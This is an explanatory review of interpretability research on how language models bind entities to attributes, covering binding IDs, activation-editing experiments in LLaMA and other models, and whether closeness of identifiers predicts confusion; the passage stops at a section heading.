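# Distance between entity identifiers in activation space and how often a language model confuses entities

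## How a language model marks which attribute belongs to which entity

Binding is a language model's internal record of which attribute belongs to which entity in the text it is processing. An entity is a thing the text mentions, such as a person named Alice, and an attribute is something the text states about it, such as living in France. A model needs this record whenever a text mentions two or more things of the same kind, as most stories, contracts and computer programs do. Since 2023, researchers have located parts of the record in open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. It consists largely of vectors (lists of numbers) that distinguish one entity or fact from the others. Any such vector is called an identifier.

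Some identifiers lie closer together than others. If a model uses identifiers to distinguish entities, we would expect it to mix up entities whose identifiers are close. This would produce a binding error, an answer that gives one entity an attribute the text assigns to another.

### Why the record lies in the activations

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts about people and countries. One text contains "Alice lives in the capital city of France" followed by "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". They then asked which city Bob lives in.

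To give the right answer, Bangkok, the model needs two pieces of information. The first is that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. The model learned this in training and stores it in its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every text. The second is that Bob goes with Thailand, which holds only in this text. Another text may put Bob in France, and then the same weights have to produce Paris. The pairing must therefore be in the model's activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each text.

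Answering "Paris" to the question about Bob would be a binding error, but answering "Vienna" would be a different kind of error, since nobody in the text lives in Austria.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector for each token, called the activation. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) studies Tulu-2-13b, which has 40 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it, so these activations are also called the residual stream. One vector can therefore carry several pieces of information at once, such as the word at that token and the entity it goes with.

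Information flows only forward through the text. The activation at "Alice" depends only on "Alice" and the text before it, so it cannot contain "France", which comes later. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) points out that the activation can still contain an address. A later activation can then associate that address with the attribute.

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies the activations by its own weight matrices to get a query vector at the token that needs information, and a key vector and a value vector at every token that might supply it. The head takes the dot product of the query q with each key k_i (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results), divides by the square root of their number of dimensions d, and turns the scores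 into shares that sum to one:

α_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

The attention head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the query-key dot product is a single number, so it doesn't show which features of the two tokens matched.

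In the example, a head working on the question about Bob should have a query that fits the key at "Thailand" better than the key at "France". How much attention Thailand gets depends on the margin between the two scores. If the scores after the division are 5 for Thailand and 2 for France, Thailand gets 95 percent of the attention. If they are 5 and 4.5, Thailand gets only 62 percent, and the rest of what the head passes on comes from France.

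### Subspaces and rank

An activation of 5,120 numbers is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, but a single kind of information often takes up far fewer. A subspace is the set of all points one can reach by adding multiples of a few fixed directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions. A tabletop, for example, has rank two because two directions are enough to reach every point on it. The binding subspace is the subspace that contains the identifiers.

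The identifiers of a few entities have low rank partly because the differences among n points span at most n − 1 dimensions. Two identifiers define a line, and three define at most a plane. Experiments can test whether the same few directions also work for new names and new texts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gives a random baseline for comparison. Three dimensions picked at random out of d hold about 3/d of a vector's squared length, or roughly 0.1 percent in the models Zhou tested. If a three-dimensional subspace found in one set of texts captures a large share of the variation in another set, it is clearly not random.

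### Interventions

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can detect information that the model never uses to produce its answer. To find out what the model does use, researchers intervene by changing an activation during a run and seeing how the answer changes.

One way to test which activations carry an attribute is to swap them between texts. Feng and Steinhardt run the model on a text that links Alice to France and on a second text with other people and countries. They replace the activations at "France", across all layers, with those at the first country in the second text. They hold the rest of the original text's activations fixed and then ask about Alice. If the model answers with the capital of the new country, the swapped activations carried the attribute.

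Adding a vector is a finer intervention. Researchers average the activations at the second entity over many texts and subtract the average at the first entity. The particular names cancel out, leaving the difference between being second and being first. Researchers can then add this difference to an activation in a new text, using a random vector of the same length as the control. Lee and colleagues intervene on a still smaller scale, in the keys of single attention heads, where they swap only the part of two keys that lies in a chosen subspace.

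### The additive formula

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the activation at an entity or attribute is a sum of two vectors, one for the content and one for the binding:

activation at the entity = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at the attribute = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here e is the entity, a is the attribute, and k numbers the pairs from zero. The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) form the binding ID. In the example, "Alice" is represented by f_E(Alice) + b_E(0) and "France" by f_A(France) + b_A(0), while "Bob" and "Thailand" have their own f vectors plus b_E(1) and b_A(1). Any other person in second place would also get b_E(1). To answer the question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with the same k as Bob. The main evidence for the formula is that swapping the b vectors of two entities, while leaving their f vectors unchanged, makes the model swap its answers.

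The same k does not mean the same vector, since b_E(1) and b_A(1) can point in different directions. Something has to relate them. Feng and colleagues posit a matrix H of low rank for which the score

b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′)

is high only when k = k′. They also suppose that H gives no weight to the f vectors, so that names and countries drop out of the comparison. An attention score has the same form. A query and a key are each a matrix times an activation, so their dot product is one activation times a matrix times another activation. Feng and Steinhardt had already speculated that certain attention heads compare binding IDs in this way.

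The formula does not determine f_E and b_E uniquely, because adding any fixed vector to every f_E and subtracting it from every b_E leaves all the activations unchanged. Experiments can therefore recover only differences between binding IDs, such as b_E(1) − b_E(0), which Feng and Steinhardt estimate from 500 samples. These differences are enough to calculate the distance between two identifiers, which is the length of their difference, but not the angle between them, which depends on where one places the zero point.

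Other work describes identifiers that encode order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found an ordering ID, which encodes the order in which entities appear. Zhou's fact address is instead in the activation at the last token of the prompt, after the question, and encodes which stated fact, by order of mention, the question is about. Zhou writes that activation as c + a_p + ε, where c is specific to the text, a_p is the address of the p-th fact and is the same in all texts, and ε is a remainder. The distance between two fact addresses therefore measures a difference in this activation between questions about different facts, and it need not equal the distance between the binding IDs of the entities in those facts.

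The additive formula also does not cover every task. Feng and Steinhardt found that when a multiple-choice prompt listed the options before the question, the model stored each label and its option together in the same activations, with no shared ID to link them.

### What distance can mean

The simplest measure of distance between two identifiers is straight-line distance, the length of their difference in the full activation space. One can also project the activations onto the binding subspace and measure the distance there. Both methods give the same number if the identifiers lie wholly inside that subspace and the estimates are exact. Comparing whole activations instead of identifiers gives a different result, because the f vectors also contribute to the distance.

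Distance weighted by attention is less intuitive than straight-line distance but probably closer to what decides the answer. The answer to the question about Bob depends on how far the score for Thailand exceeds the score for France, which is b_E(1)ᵀ H (b_A(1) − b_A(0)). Suppose identifiers had only two coordinates, and H multiplied the first by ten and the second by zero. Two identifiers five units apart along the second coordinate would then be indistinguishable, while two that were half a unit apart along the first could be easy to separate, even though the straight-line distance between them is smaller.

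Entities with similar names have similar f vectors, but the formula allows their identifiers to lie far apart. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that called the correct tool for sending an email but selected the wrong person named Alex. The shared name is enough to explain this wrong-entity error, so it is not evidence about the spacing of identifiers.

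*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured distances between mentions of entities to test whether mentions of the same real-world entity cluster together, so that "Georgia" the country separates from "Georgia" the US state. Twenty dimensions were enough to show most of the clustering. The separation between an entity's mentions and those of other entities correlated only weakly, at about 0.18, with how accurately Llama-2-13B told the entity apart from an alternative. These distances differ from distances between identifiers, which mark an entity's role in one text, because they reflect what a model has learned about the world.

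Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to predict individual errors in seven models from an entity's place in the list and from the overlap between whole entity vectors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, place in the list alone scored between 0.59 and 0.84, and adding overlap raised the score by at most 0.005. This counts against whole-vector similarity as a predictor, but it leaves the distance between identifiers largely untested. A whole vector contains the name, f_E, as well as the identifier, b_E, and the name may affect the overlap much more than the identifier does.

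### Errors and edits

Experiments on binding report similar-looking percentages that measure different things. Some measure how often a model makes mistakes when its activations are left unchanged. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of pairs, each an entity and a task word, then asked for the word that went with one entity. With eight pairs and no filler text before the question, the accuracy of eight models ranged from 27 to 96 percent. Some wrong answers may not have been binding errors, because the models could also answer with words that were not on the list.

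An error alone does not show whether the model lost the pairing or kept it and failed to use it. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that either account can reproduce any given recall curve exactly. Probes can partly distinguish the two. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used eight pairs, drawn at random for each trial so that a name by itself gave no clue to its attribute. On the trials that the model got wrong, a linear probe recovered the right word from the activation at the end of the question about 32 percent of the time on average across 14 models, compared with 12.5 percent for picking one of the eight words at random. So in some failures the correct answer was present and something went wrong later, which close identifiers alone would not obviously explain.

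*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested CodeLlama-13B on a task about objects in boxes, erasing one signal from the activation at an object's token. About 80 percent of the resulting errors named an object one position away from the target. This suggests which alternatives are nearest to the target when the model's internal state is damaged, but it doesn't measure how often the undamaged model picks a neighbor.

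Zhou took lists of four facts and added a vector meant to redirect a question from one fact to another. The success rate, the share of cases in which the model gave the intended answer, was 84.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9 percent for Gemma-3-4B and 36.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. When Zhou instead added the exact change that the model itself makes in that list when the question switches, the success rate was 91.9 percent for Llama and about 97 percent for Qwen and Gemma. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from the first vector, which is an average over other texts and fits some models better than others, so Llama's 64 percent failure rate does not measure how often it confuses facts.

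There is a simple reason to expect distance to matter for all of these quantities. Zhou considers a model whose internal state is the right address plus random noise, and which picks the nearest address. With two addresses, it errs when the noise carries the state more than halfway to the wrong one. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each direction, this happens 2 percent of the time when the addresses are 4σ apart, 16 percent at 2σ and 31 percent at σ. Real models may not work this way. An entity's position in a text could also affect the spacing of identifiers and the error rate separately, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. The questions are therefore whether a smaller distance between identifiers means more confusion and, if so, whether the distance is the cause.

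## Moving two binding IDs towards each other in a two-entity text

The idea that a language model confuses entities whose identifiers lie close together goes back to Feng and Steinhardt (2023, published at ICLR 2024). They moved two binding IDs in the activation space of Meta's open-weight model LLaMA-13b and measured how often it still matched each person with the right country. The model did about as well as guessing when the IDs were close together and usually answered correctly when they were far apart.

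The experiment builds on a simpler one in the larger LLaMA-30b, which tested whether Feng and Steinhardt had found the identifiers at all.

### Swapping two identifiers

The swap uses differences between binding IDs, which Feng and Steinhardt estimated from 500 samples. The difference is Δ_E = b_E(1) − b_E(0) for the people and Δ_A for the countries. Each is a stack of vectors, one per layer, because the edits change a token's activations in every layer at once. For people, the edits also cover the token right after the name, because binding information was found there too.

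Adding Δ_E to the activation at "Alice" and subtracting it from the activation at "Bob" swaps the two people's identifiers, so Alice has the identifier that matches Thailand and Bob has the one that matches France. If the additive formula is right, the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the countries' identifiers instead should have the same effect, and swapping both pairs should restore the original answers. The table shows LLaMA-30b's accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it agrees with the original text.

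| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's identifiers | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Feng and Steinhardt then repeated all three swaps with random vectors of the same length. Accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, so it depends on the direction of the edit and hardly at all on its size.

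The accuracy measure compares only the probabilities of the two people's cities, so every mistake is a binding error. Guessing gives 50 percent, and an accuracy of zero means that the model gave the other person's city the higher probability every time.

The measure also corrects for a position bias. The way LLaMA models encode position let Feng and Steinhardt change where an activation appears to be in the text. Moving the two people past each other left the answers almost unchanged, which suggests that a binding ID is more than a token's position. But moving a country later in the text raised its probability, whichever person the question was about. To correct for this, they subtract the median log probability for attributes in the same position from each log probability. Suppose the median is −2 for the first city and −1 for the second. If a question about Alice gives −1.2 for Paris and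 −1.0 for Bangkok, Bangkok is the more probable answer. After the correction, Paris is 0.8 above its median and Bangkok is at its median, so the answer counts as Paris.

This correction makes sense for testing whether the activations contain the pairing, but it may make the model look more accurate than it is without the correction.

Feng and Steinhardt ran the same swaps on a harder task in LLaMA-65b. The question adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asks which color Elizabeth likes, so the model has to get from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to tan. Without edits, accuracy was 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. After a single swap it was between 0.24 and 0.28, which means that the model followed the new pairing about three quarters of the time, roughly as often as it had answered correctly before the swap. The extra reasoning is the most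 likely source of its mistakes, since LLaMA-30b made almost none when it only had to name the city.

Swapping two identifiers leaves the distance between them unchanged. To test distance, Feng and Steinhardt had to put the identifiers in new places.

### The grid

The grid experiment uses texts with two people and two countries. Feng and Steinhardt first erase the difference between the two binding IDs by subtracting Δ_E from the second person's activations and Δ_A from the second country's. Both people then have the identifier b_E(0), both countries have b_A(0), and accuracy falls to chance.

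They then give each pair a new identifier. For this they need directions to move in, and texts with two entities supply only one, the difference between the first ID and the second. Texts with three entities supply two, Δ(1) from the first ID to the second and Δ(2) from the first to the third. Together these span a plane, and any point in it has two coordinates, η and ν:

h_E(η, ν) = η Δ_E(1) + ν Δ_E(2)

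h_A(η, ν) = η Δ_A(1) + ν Δ_A(2)

The point (0, 0) is the first binding ID, (1, 0) is the second and (0, 1) is the third. The point (0.5, 0) is halfway between the first two and does not correspond to any position in the list.

Feng and Steinhardt add the vectors for one point to the first person and country, and the vectors for another point to the second person and country. The two people's identifiers then differ by

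(η₁ − η₀) Δ_E(1) + (ν₁ − ν₀) Δ_E(2)

The starting vector b_E(0) cancels out, so the researchers can control the distance between two identifiers without knowing either one. They hold the first pair at a fixed point, move the second pair over a grid of points and record the accuracy at each. They then repeat this with the first pair fixed somewhere else.

Accuracy was close to 50 percent when the second pair was near the first and consistently high when it was far away, including at points with negative coordinates and points outside the triangle formed by the three original IDs.

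Chance-level accuracy is expected at the fixed point, where both people have the same identifier and so do both countries, because the binding information does not favor either pairing. Feng and Steinhardt treat this result as a check that the erasure worked. The points around it are more informative because they include a region where the identifiers differ but the model still cannot use the difference. If any difference were enough, accuracy would jump as soon as the second pair moved away from the fixed point.

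The results at distant points help rule out two other explanations. If the editing itself damaged the activations and caused errors wherever the identifiers ended up, accuracy should have stayed low at distant points too. The idea that the model recognizes only a fixed set of identifiers, one for each place in the list, would not explain why it can also use points that belong to no place.

### Identifiers from other tasks

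Feng and Steinhardt used the same method of erasing and replacing to test whether binding IDs from one kind of text work in another. They took texts about three people and three countries, erased the differences between the binding IDs, and added differences estimated from other tasks. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the new identifiers | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
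| Parallel lists | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
| Foods | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| Colored shapes | The square is green. | 0.71 |
| Biographies | A name followed by a description about a sentence long | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |
| No vectors | | 0.30 |

The result for colored shapes is the most striking, because those texts contain no people or places and their entities are colors. Biographies transfer poorly, probably because the attribute spans many tokens and the method takes an average at only one of them.

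The transfer suggests that many tasks share at least part of a binding subspace, so measurements on artificial sentences about capitals may have some relevance to other kinds of text. They would have none if each kind of text had its own identifiers. The drop from 0.88 to 0.71 shows that the match is imperfect.

The random vectors had the same length as the real differences, so they put the second and third identifiers at the same straight-line distance from the first. Accuracy nevertheless stayed at chance. Feng and Steinhardt's claim that distance reflects how well the model can tell two identifiers apart can therefore only be true of distance within the binding subspace.

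### Attention as the measure of distance

Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads compare binding IDs. This would also explain which directions in the binding subspace matter, because the attention score could be the measure of distance there. Later studies of individual attention heads examine this idea.

The matrix H that Feng and colleagues later proposed makes the suggestion easier to work with. To answer both questions correctly, the model needs a positive margin between the right attribute's score and the wrong one's each time. Write δ_E for the difference between the two entities' identifiers, b_E(1) − b_E(0), and δ_A for the same difference between the attributes. The two margins then add up to

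b_E(0)ᵀ H (b_A(0) − b_A(1)) + b_E(1)ᵀ H (b_A(1) − b_A(0)) = δ_Eᵀ H δ_A

This explains the swap results. Swapping the people's identifiers reverses the sign of δ_E and makes the total negative, so the model can no longer answer both questions correctly. Swapping both kinds of identifier reverses two signs and leaves the total unchanged. A random vector has little effect because H gives weight to only a few directions.

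In the grid experiment, the people's and the countries' identifiers always move together. By the formula, halving the distance halves both δ_E and δ_A, so the total margin falls to a quarter. Halving only the distance between the people's identifiers would reduce the margin to half. The grid therefore can't show whether close entity identifiers alone, or close attribute identifiers alone, would cause as much confusion. In ordinary texts, the two distances may shrink at different rates.

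If the margin grows with the square of the distance, average accuracy should stay near 50 percent at first and then climb. In Zhou's model, where the internal state is an address plus random noise, accuracy should climb steadily from the start. A curve of accuracy against distance would help distinguish these two cases, but Feng and Steinhardt present their results as colored grids and fit no curve. This also makes it hard to say how close two binding IDs can be before the language model confuses the entities. Zhou later fitted a relation of this kind for fact addresses, and distance to the nearest neighbor explained 82 percent of the variation within models in how well an edit reached a fact.

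Attention may not be the only operation that can compare identifiers. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". Swapping the binding IDs reversed the answer 100 percent of the time, both in a standard transformer and in a plain network that had no attention and took in the whole sequence at once.

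The training data made more difference. When each word in it served only as an entity or only as an attribute, the swap reversed just 44 percent of answers. Li and Webb's networks handle five-word sequences and may read out an identifier very differently from LLaMA. Still, their result means that a successful swap is not by itself evidence that attention compares the identifiers. Their swaps, like those in LLaMA-30b, left the distance between the identifiers unchanged.

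### From two entities to three or more

In the grid experiment, the experimenters bring the identifiers close together by editing the model's activations. Without edits, LLaMA-30b answered 99 to 100 percent of the simple questions correctly, so the identifiers of two entities normally seem to be far enough apart. The grid shows what happens if two identifiers nearly coincide, but not whether they ever do so in ordinary use. Its 50 percent accuracy is therefore not an estimate of how often a model confuses people when its activations are unedited.

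Binding IDs may nearly collide in longer lists, where more of them have to share the same few dimensions. The grid cannot test this because each text has only two entities, although the directions come from texts with three. Two entities also allow only one wrong answer. A longer list would test the role of distance much better, because it would show whether the model picks the entity with the nearest binding ID or just any other entity. If binding IDs encode order of mention, as *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* proposes, the most likely wrong answers would be the correct entity's neighbors in the list.

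A text with two entities may also be an unusually easy case, because one entity is always first and the other always last. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models can locate an entity by its position at the beginning or end of a text, but do so unreliably for entities in the middle.

Feng and colleagues extended the method in Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Llama 2, by moving both identifiers to the midpoint between them instead of moving one onto the other. At the midpoint, the model should give each answer a probability of one half. They then calculated which small joint changes to an entity and an attribute would restore the right answer, and kept the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120. The entity and the attribute have to move in directions that match under H, so moving the identifiers apart is not enough on its own.

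Feng and colleagues found these directions in texts with two entities, but they also worked with texts with three. Swapping only the part of the activations that lies in the 50 dimensions exchanged the attributes of any two of the three entities. For the second and third entities, this worked better than swapping within the plane spanned by the average differences between the three IDs. They suggest that the averages may contain errors unrelated to binding, or that the identifiers vary from text to text. Feng and Steinhardt's grid lies in a plane of this kind, so a point on it may be some way from the identifier that an entity has in a particular text.

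They also used the 50 dimensions to measure how similar two activations are. In texts with two entities, this measure grouped each name with its own attribute. With three entities, it did not clearly separate the second from the third, even though the swaps had shown that the same subspace captures the difference between them. Feng and colleagues conclude that their method may be too noisy for more than two entities. This matters for any study of crowding, because two identifiers can look close under an imperfect measure even when the model does not confuse them.

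### Multiple-choice questions

In the multiple-choice prompts that Feng and Steinhardt found to work without a shared ID, the model classifies a movie review as positive or negative and answers with a letter. The options come before the review, so the model has to link each letter to its option before the review shows which letter is needed. LLaMA-30b could not do the task, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions.

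In one prompt, C stood for "Negative" and A for "Positive". In the other, the letters were swapped, but "Negative" still came first. Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from the end of each option line in one prompt to the same place in the other. Copying only the activations at the last token of the option word and the whitespace after it made the model switch letters in nearly every case.

Those two tokens and the order of the options are the same in both prompts. If the activations contained only the option and a binding ID, the copies would have been identical to what they replaced, and nothing would have changed. So the activations must also have contained the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. The model doesn't need to match one identifier with another here, so there is no distance between binding IDs that could make it confuse the options. It might still confuse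 two options with similar activations, but the cause would be their content.

Most multiple-choice tests put the question first, so a model can evaluate each option as it processes the text. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied this format in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with four options per question. They trained linear probes to find the winning option in the activations, then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in place. Right after the last option, in the middle layers, the probes could still identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. They could identify the letter only in the later layers, at the tokens just before the answer.

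The models thus seem to choose a place in the list and then look up its letter. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting models, supports a similar account, in which the model stores the answer's position as a number from one to four and then retrieves the letter at that position. So when the question comes first, the model appears to use an identifier based on order after all, and crowding among the four positions could lead to wrong letters. Wong and colleagues did not measure the distances between the positions or whether the model picks the wrong letter more often when they are close.

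## Shifting one entity along the direction that encodes order

Feng and Steinhardt's grid had only two entities, so it could not show which wrong entity a model picks when there are several. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui used texts with seven entities and found a direction in activation space along which an entity's place in the list increases. They then moved one entity along this direction in equal steps and recorded which attribute the model gave.

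### Seven boxes

Each text states what seven boxes contain ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ...") and ends with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box Z contains the". The boxes are the entities and their contents are the attributes. The researchers used 1,000 of these texts, plus five more sets in which people sell, apply, move, bring or push things.

From each text, they took the activation at the box's letter in the unfinished sentence. Feng and Steinhardt had edited people and countries at their first mention. Editing the later mention leaves the list as it was and changes only what the model looks up in it. This avoids a problem with Feng and Steinhardt's grid, where an entity and its attribute always moved together.

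The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They did not give it the order of the boxes, but in the middle layers of Llama2-7B, such as layer 8, the activations lined up by order along one direction, whatever letters the boxes had. An entity's position along this direction is its ordering ID. In other layers, the activations for different orders overlapped. Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code, had a similar direction.

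### One step per box

To test whether the model uses this direction, the researchers edited the activation x of the first box:

x* = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

The matrix B reads off an activation's coordinates on the first two principal components, and Bᵀ turns coordinates back into an activation. The number of steps is β, which runs from zero to six, v is the step size, and α scales the whole edit. In Llama2-7B, v was 2.5 and α was 3. An activation that starts at coordinate s on the order direction therefore ends up at

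s + 3(s + 2.5β) = 4s + 7.5β

Each additional step moves the entity's activation 7.5 units along the direction that encodes order. The researchers chose the step size separately for each model (1.3 units for Llama3-8B), so it does not measure the distance between two ordering IDs.

One step along the direction usually made the model answer with the contents of the second box, two steps with the contents of the third, and so on. The table shows Llama2-7B's answers to a question about the first box in each of three texts.

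| Contents of the boxes, in order | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |
| letter, boot, fan, crown, guitar, bag, watch | boot | fan | crown | guitar | watch | watch |
| cross, ice, ring, plane, clock, paper, engine | ice | ring | ring | clock | paper | engine |

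Averages over many texts show the same progression. The researchers compared each attribute's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability, before and after the edit. The score of the first box's attribute falls as the number of steps grows. Every other attribute's score rises until the shift roughly reaches its box, then declines. After three steps, for instance, the most common answer was the contents of the fourth box.

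In a second version, the researchers replaced the fixed step with the average difference in coordinates between boxes in the first position and boxes in the target position. The results were similar, so the effect does not depend on a hand-picked step size.

### Ranges on the direction

Some answers in the table repeat and others never appear. In the first text, two steps and three steps both give "map", and no number of steps gives "coat". The researchers attribute this to each order occupying a range on the direction rather than a single point. The activations of first boxes start at slightly different coordinates in different texts, so the same step can leave one activation inside its current range and carry another past the next range.

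The table also suggests that the ranges have different widths. All steps within a text are the same length. If the ranges were equally wide, a text could have repeats (if its steps were shorter than a range) or skips (if they were longer), but not both before the end of the list. The first and third texts have both. If the answer depends only on this coordinate, the third box's range in those texts must be at least one step wide, and the fourth box's range must be narrower than a step.

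Dai, Heinzerling and Inui print 18 such examples, with 108 answers. Of these, 88 match the number of steps and the other 20 are off by one place. Of those 20, 17 go one place too far, and 10 occur at step five. The later ranges may be narrower, as Zhou's measurements of fact addresses would suggest, or the chosen step may have been slightly too long and the excess added up. The examples are illustrations, not a random sample, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

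The ranges explain why a small displacement makes the model answer with a neighboring box's attribute. An activation moving along a line from the first box's range crosses the second's before it reaches the third's. The scores also change gradually, so the first attribute to score higher than the correct one normally belongs to an adjacent box. If the seven identifiers were all equally far from one another, which is possible in six dimensions, a small random displacement could favor any of the six wrong boxes.

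Zhou's model of an address plus random noise shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose seven addresses lie on a line, with neighbors 2σ apart. For an entity with neighbors on both sides, the model picks the wrong address about 32 percent of the time. It picks one at least two places away only 0.3 percent of the time. The first and last entities have only one neighbor, so the model gets them wrong half as often.

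Errors that the model makes without edited activations may be less regular, especially in long lists, where *Mixing Mechanisms* found that the positional signal becomes diffuse in the middle. The wrong answers in the seven-box experiment come from editing activations. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui do not report how often the unedited model names the wrong box, or whether that box is usually a neighbor of the correct one.

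The results suggest a link between the order direction and performance. Float-7B is better at this kind of task than Llama2-7B, and editing it changed the scores more, by up to about 10 for one attribute compared with about 5 for Llama2-7B. But each editing step was also larger for Float-7B, at 12.75 units instead of 7.5, which may account for much of the difference.

### Order and token position

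A box that comes later in the list also comes later in the text, so the direction might encode token position instead of order. The researchers tested this in three ways.

The first test added varying amounts of filler, such as "I will find out that", in front of the list. This changes every box's token position but not its order. The coordinate on the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. However, filler at the front shifts all the boxes equally, so this test rules out only the possibility that the direction encodes absolute position.

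The second test also changes the distances between boxes. The researchers repeated a fixed phrase, such as "the PC is in Box Z", so that boxes at different places in the order had the same token position. Principal component analysis still found a direction along which order increased.

For the third test, they inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first box, so an interjection now occupied the second box's old token position. If a step moved the activation to the next token position, it should no longer have led to the second box's contents. But the edits worked about as well as before.

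Zhou reached a similar result for fact addresses by making some facts longer than others. When order and distance in tokens pointed to different facts, the edit selected the fact with the right order more often than the one at the right distance. The difference was 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

The direction mainly encodes when the text mentions something, whether or not the text binds it to anything. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui also wrote texts that mention an apple and a box without saying that one is in the other. The order coordinates of the object and the box still correlated strongly, only slightly less than in the original texts. The model can use order to find an attribute because a box and its contents usually hold the same position in their respective lists. In texts where several objects share a box, related pairs still tended to have closer coordinates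 than unrelated ones.

### A grid of entities and relations

Each entity in the seven-box task has one attribute. Most texts say several things about the same person or object, so the order of the entities alone cannot identify the right attribute. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) tests Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on short stories with three entities and four relations, twelve attributes in all. The stories are about countries, cities, jobs, objects and people's relationships.

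The researchers gave each attribute an entity index and a relation index, numbered by the order in which the story introduces the entities and relations. In one story, a table is manufactured in Australia and designed in Italy, so Australia has the indices (1, 1) and Italy has (1, 2). A brush is then designed in France and manufactured in China. France has (2, 2) and China has (2, 1), although China comes later, because the story introduced manufacturing before design.

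To look for these indices, the researchers applied partial least squares regression to the layer 15 activations at each attribute's token. This method finds directions in which activations vary together with known labels, here the two indices, whereas principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most. The predictions were nearly perfect, and accuracy leveled off at between two and five directions. Plotted on the two strongest directions, the activations formed a rough grid, with attributes of the same entity lined up one way and attributes with the same relation lined up the other.

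The grid's even appearance is weak evidence about distances, because the regression also succeeded when Dai and colleagues replaced the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 with unevenly spaced numbers such as 1, 5, 30, 100. They conclude that the activations preserve the order of the cells but not exact numerical values.

Relations with similar meanings also lie closer together in the subspace. In one story, Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. The representation of "coach" resembled that of "editor", and "guard" resembled "student". Distance on the grid may therefore depend on meaning as well as order, although the researchers did not test whether the model confuses such pairs more often.

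### Moving an attribute around the grid

To check that the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues moved the activations of attributes to 10,000 points in the plane of the two strongest directions. They asked for each attribute by analogy, because a direct question could let the model find the answer by matching phrases. For example, if Sean now lives in Perm and Jose in Berlin, the prompt gives the pair "Sean to Perm" and the model has to complete "Jose to".

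Each attribute's score was highest within its own cell of the plane and fell smoothly away from the center, which extends the pattern from the seven boxes to two dimensions. The researchers recorded the score of the attribute they had moved, so the map mainly shows where an attribute has to be for the model to find it. It doesn't directly show which wrong attribute the model would choose instead.

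They also steered the lookup, as in the seven-box experiment. In the story about the table and the brush, the prompt gives "table to Australia" and asks about the brush, so the correct answer is China. Shifting the relation index at "Australia" from 1 to 2 lowered the score for China and raised the score for France, where the brush was designed. Shifting the entity index at the queried entity, or either index at the last token, had the corresponding effect. The results measure changes in scores, not the share of answers that switched.

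The activations kept a similar grid arrangement when the researchers removed some attributes of the second and third entities or shuffled their order. Directions found in the original stories predicted the indices in the altered ones with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction. Directions found in the altered stories also predicted the indices in the originals. In 13 patterns that gave different relations to different entities, directions fitted to each pattern reached an R² of about 0.95.

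Transfer between subjects was less reliable. In a shorter version of the work, Dai and colleagues report an R² typically between 0.45 and 0.8 when they used directions from one subject, such as cities, to predict indices in another. Predictions improved when they added the average difference between the two subjects' activations. But they calculated this difference separately for each pair of indices, so it may have supplied part of the answer, as they partly acknowledge.

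### What the second coordinate separates

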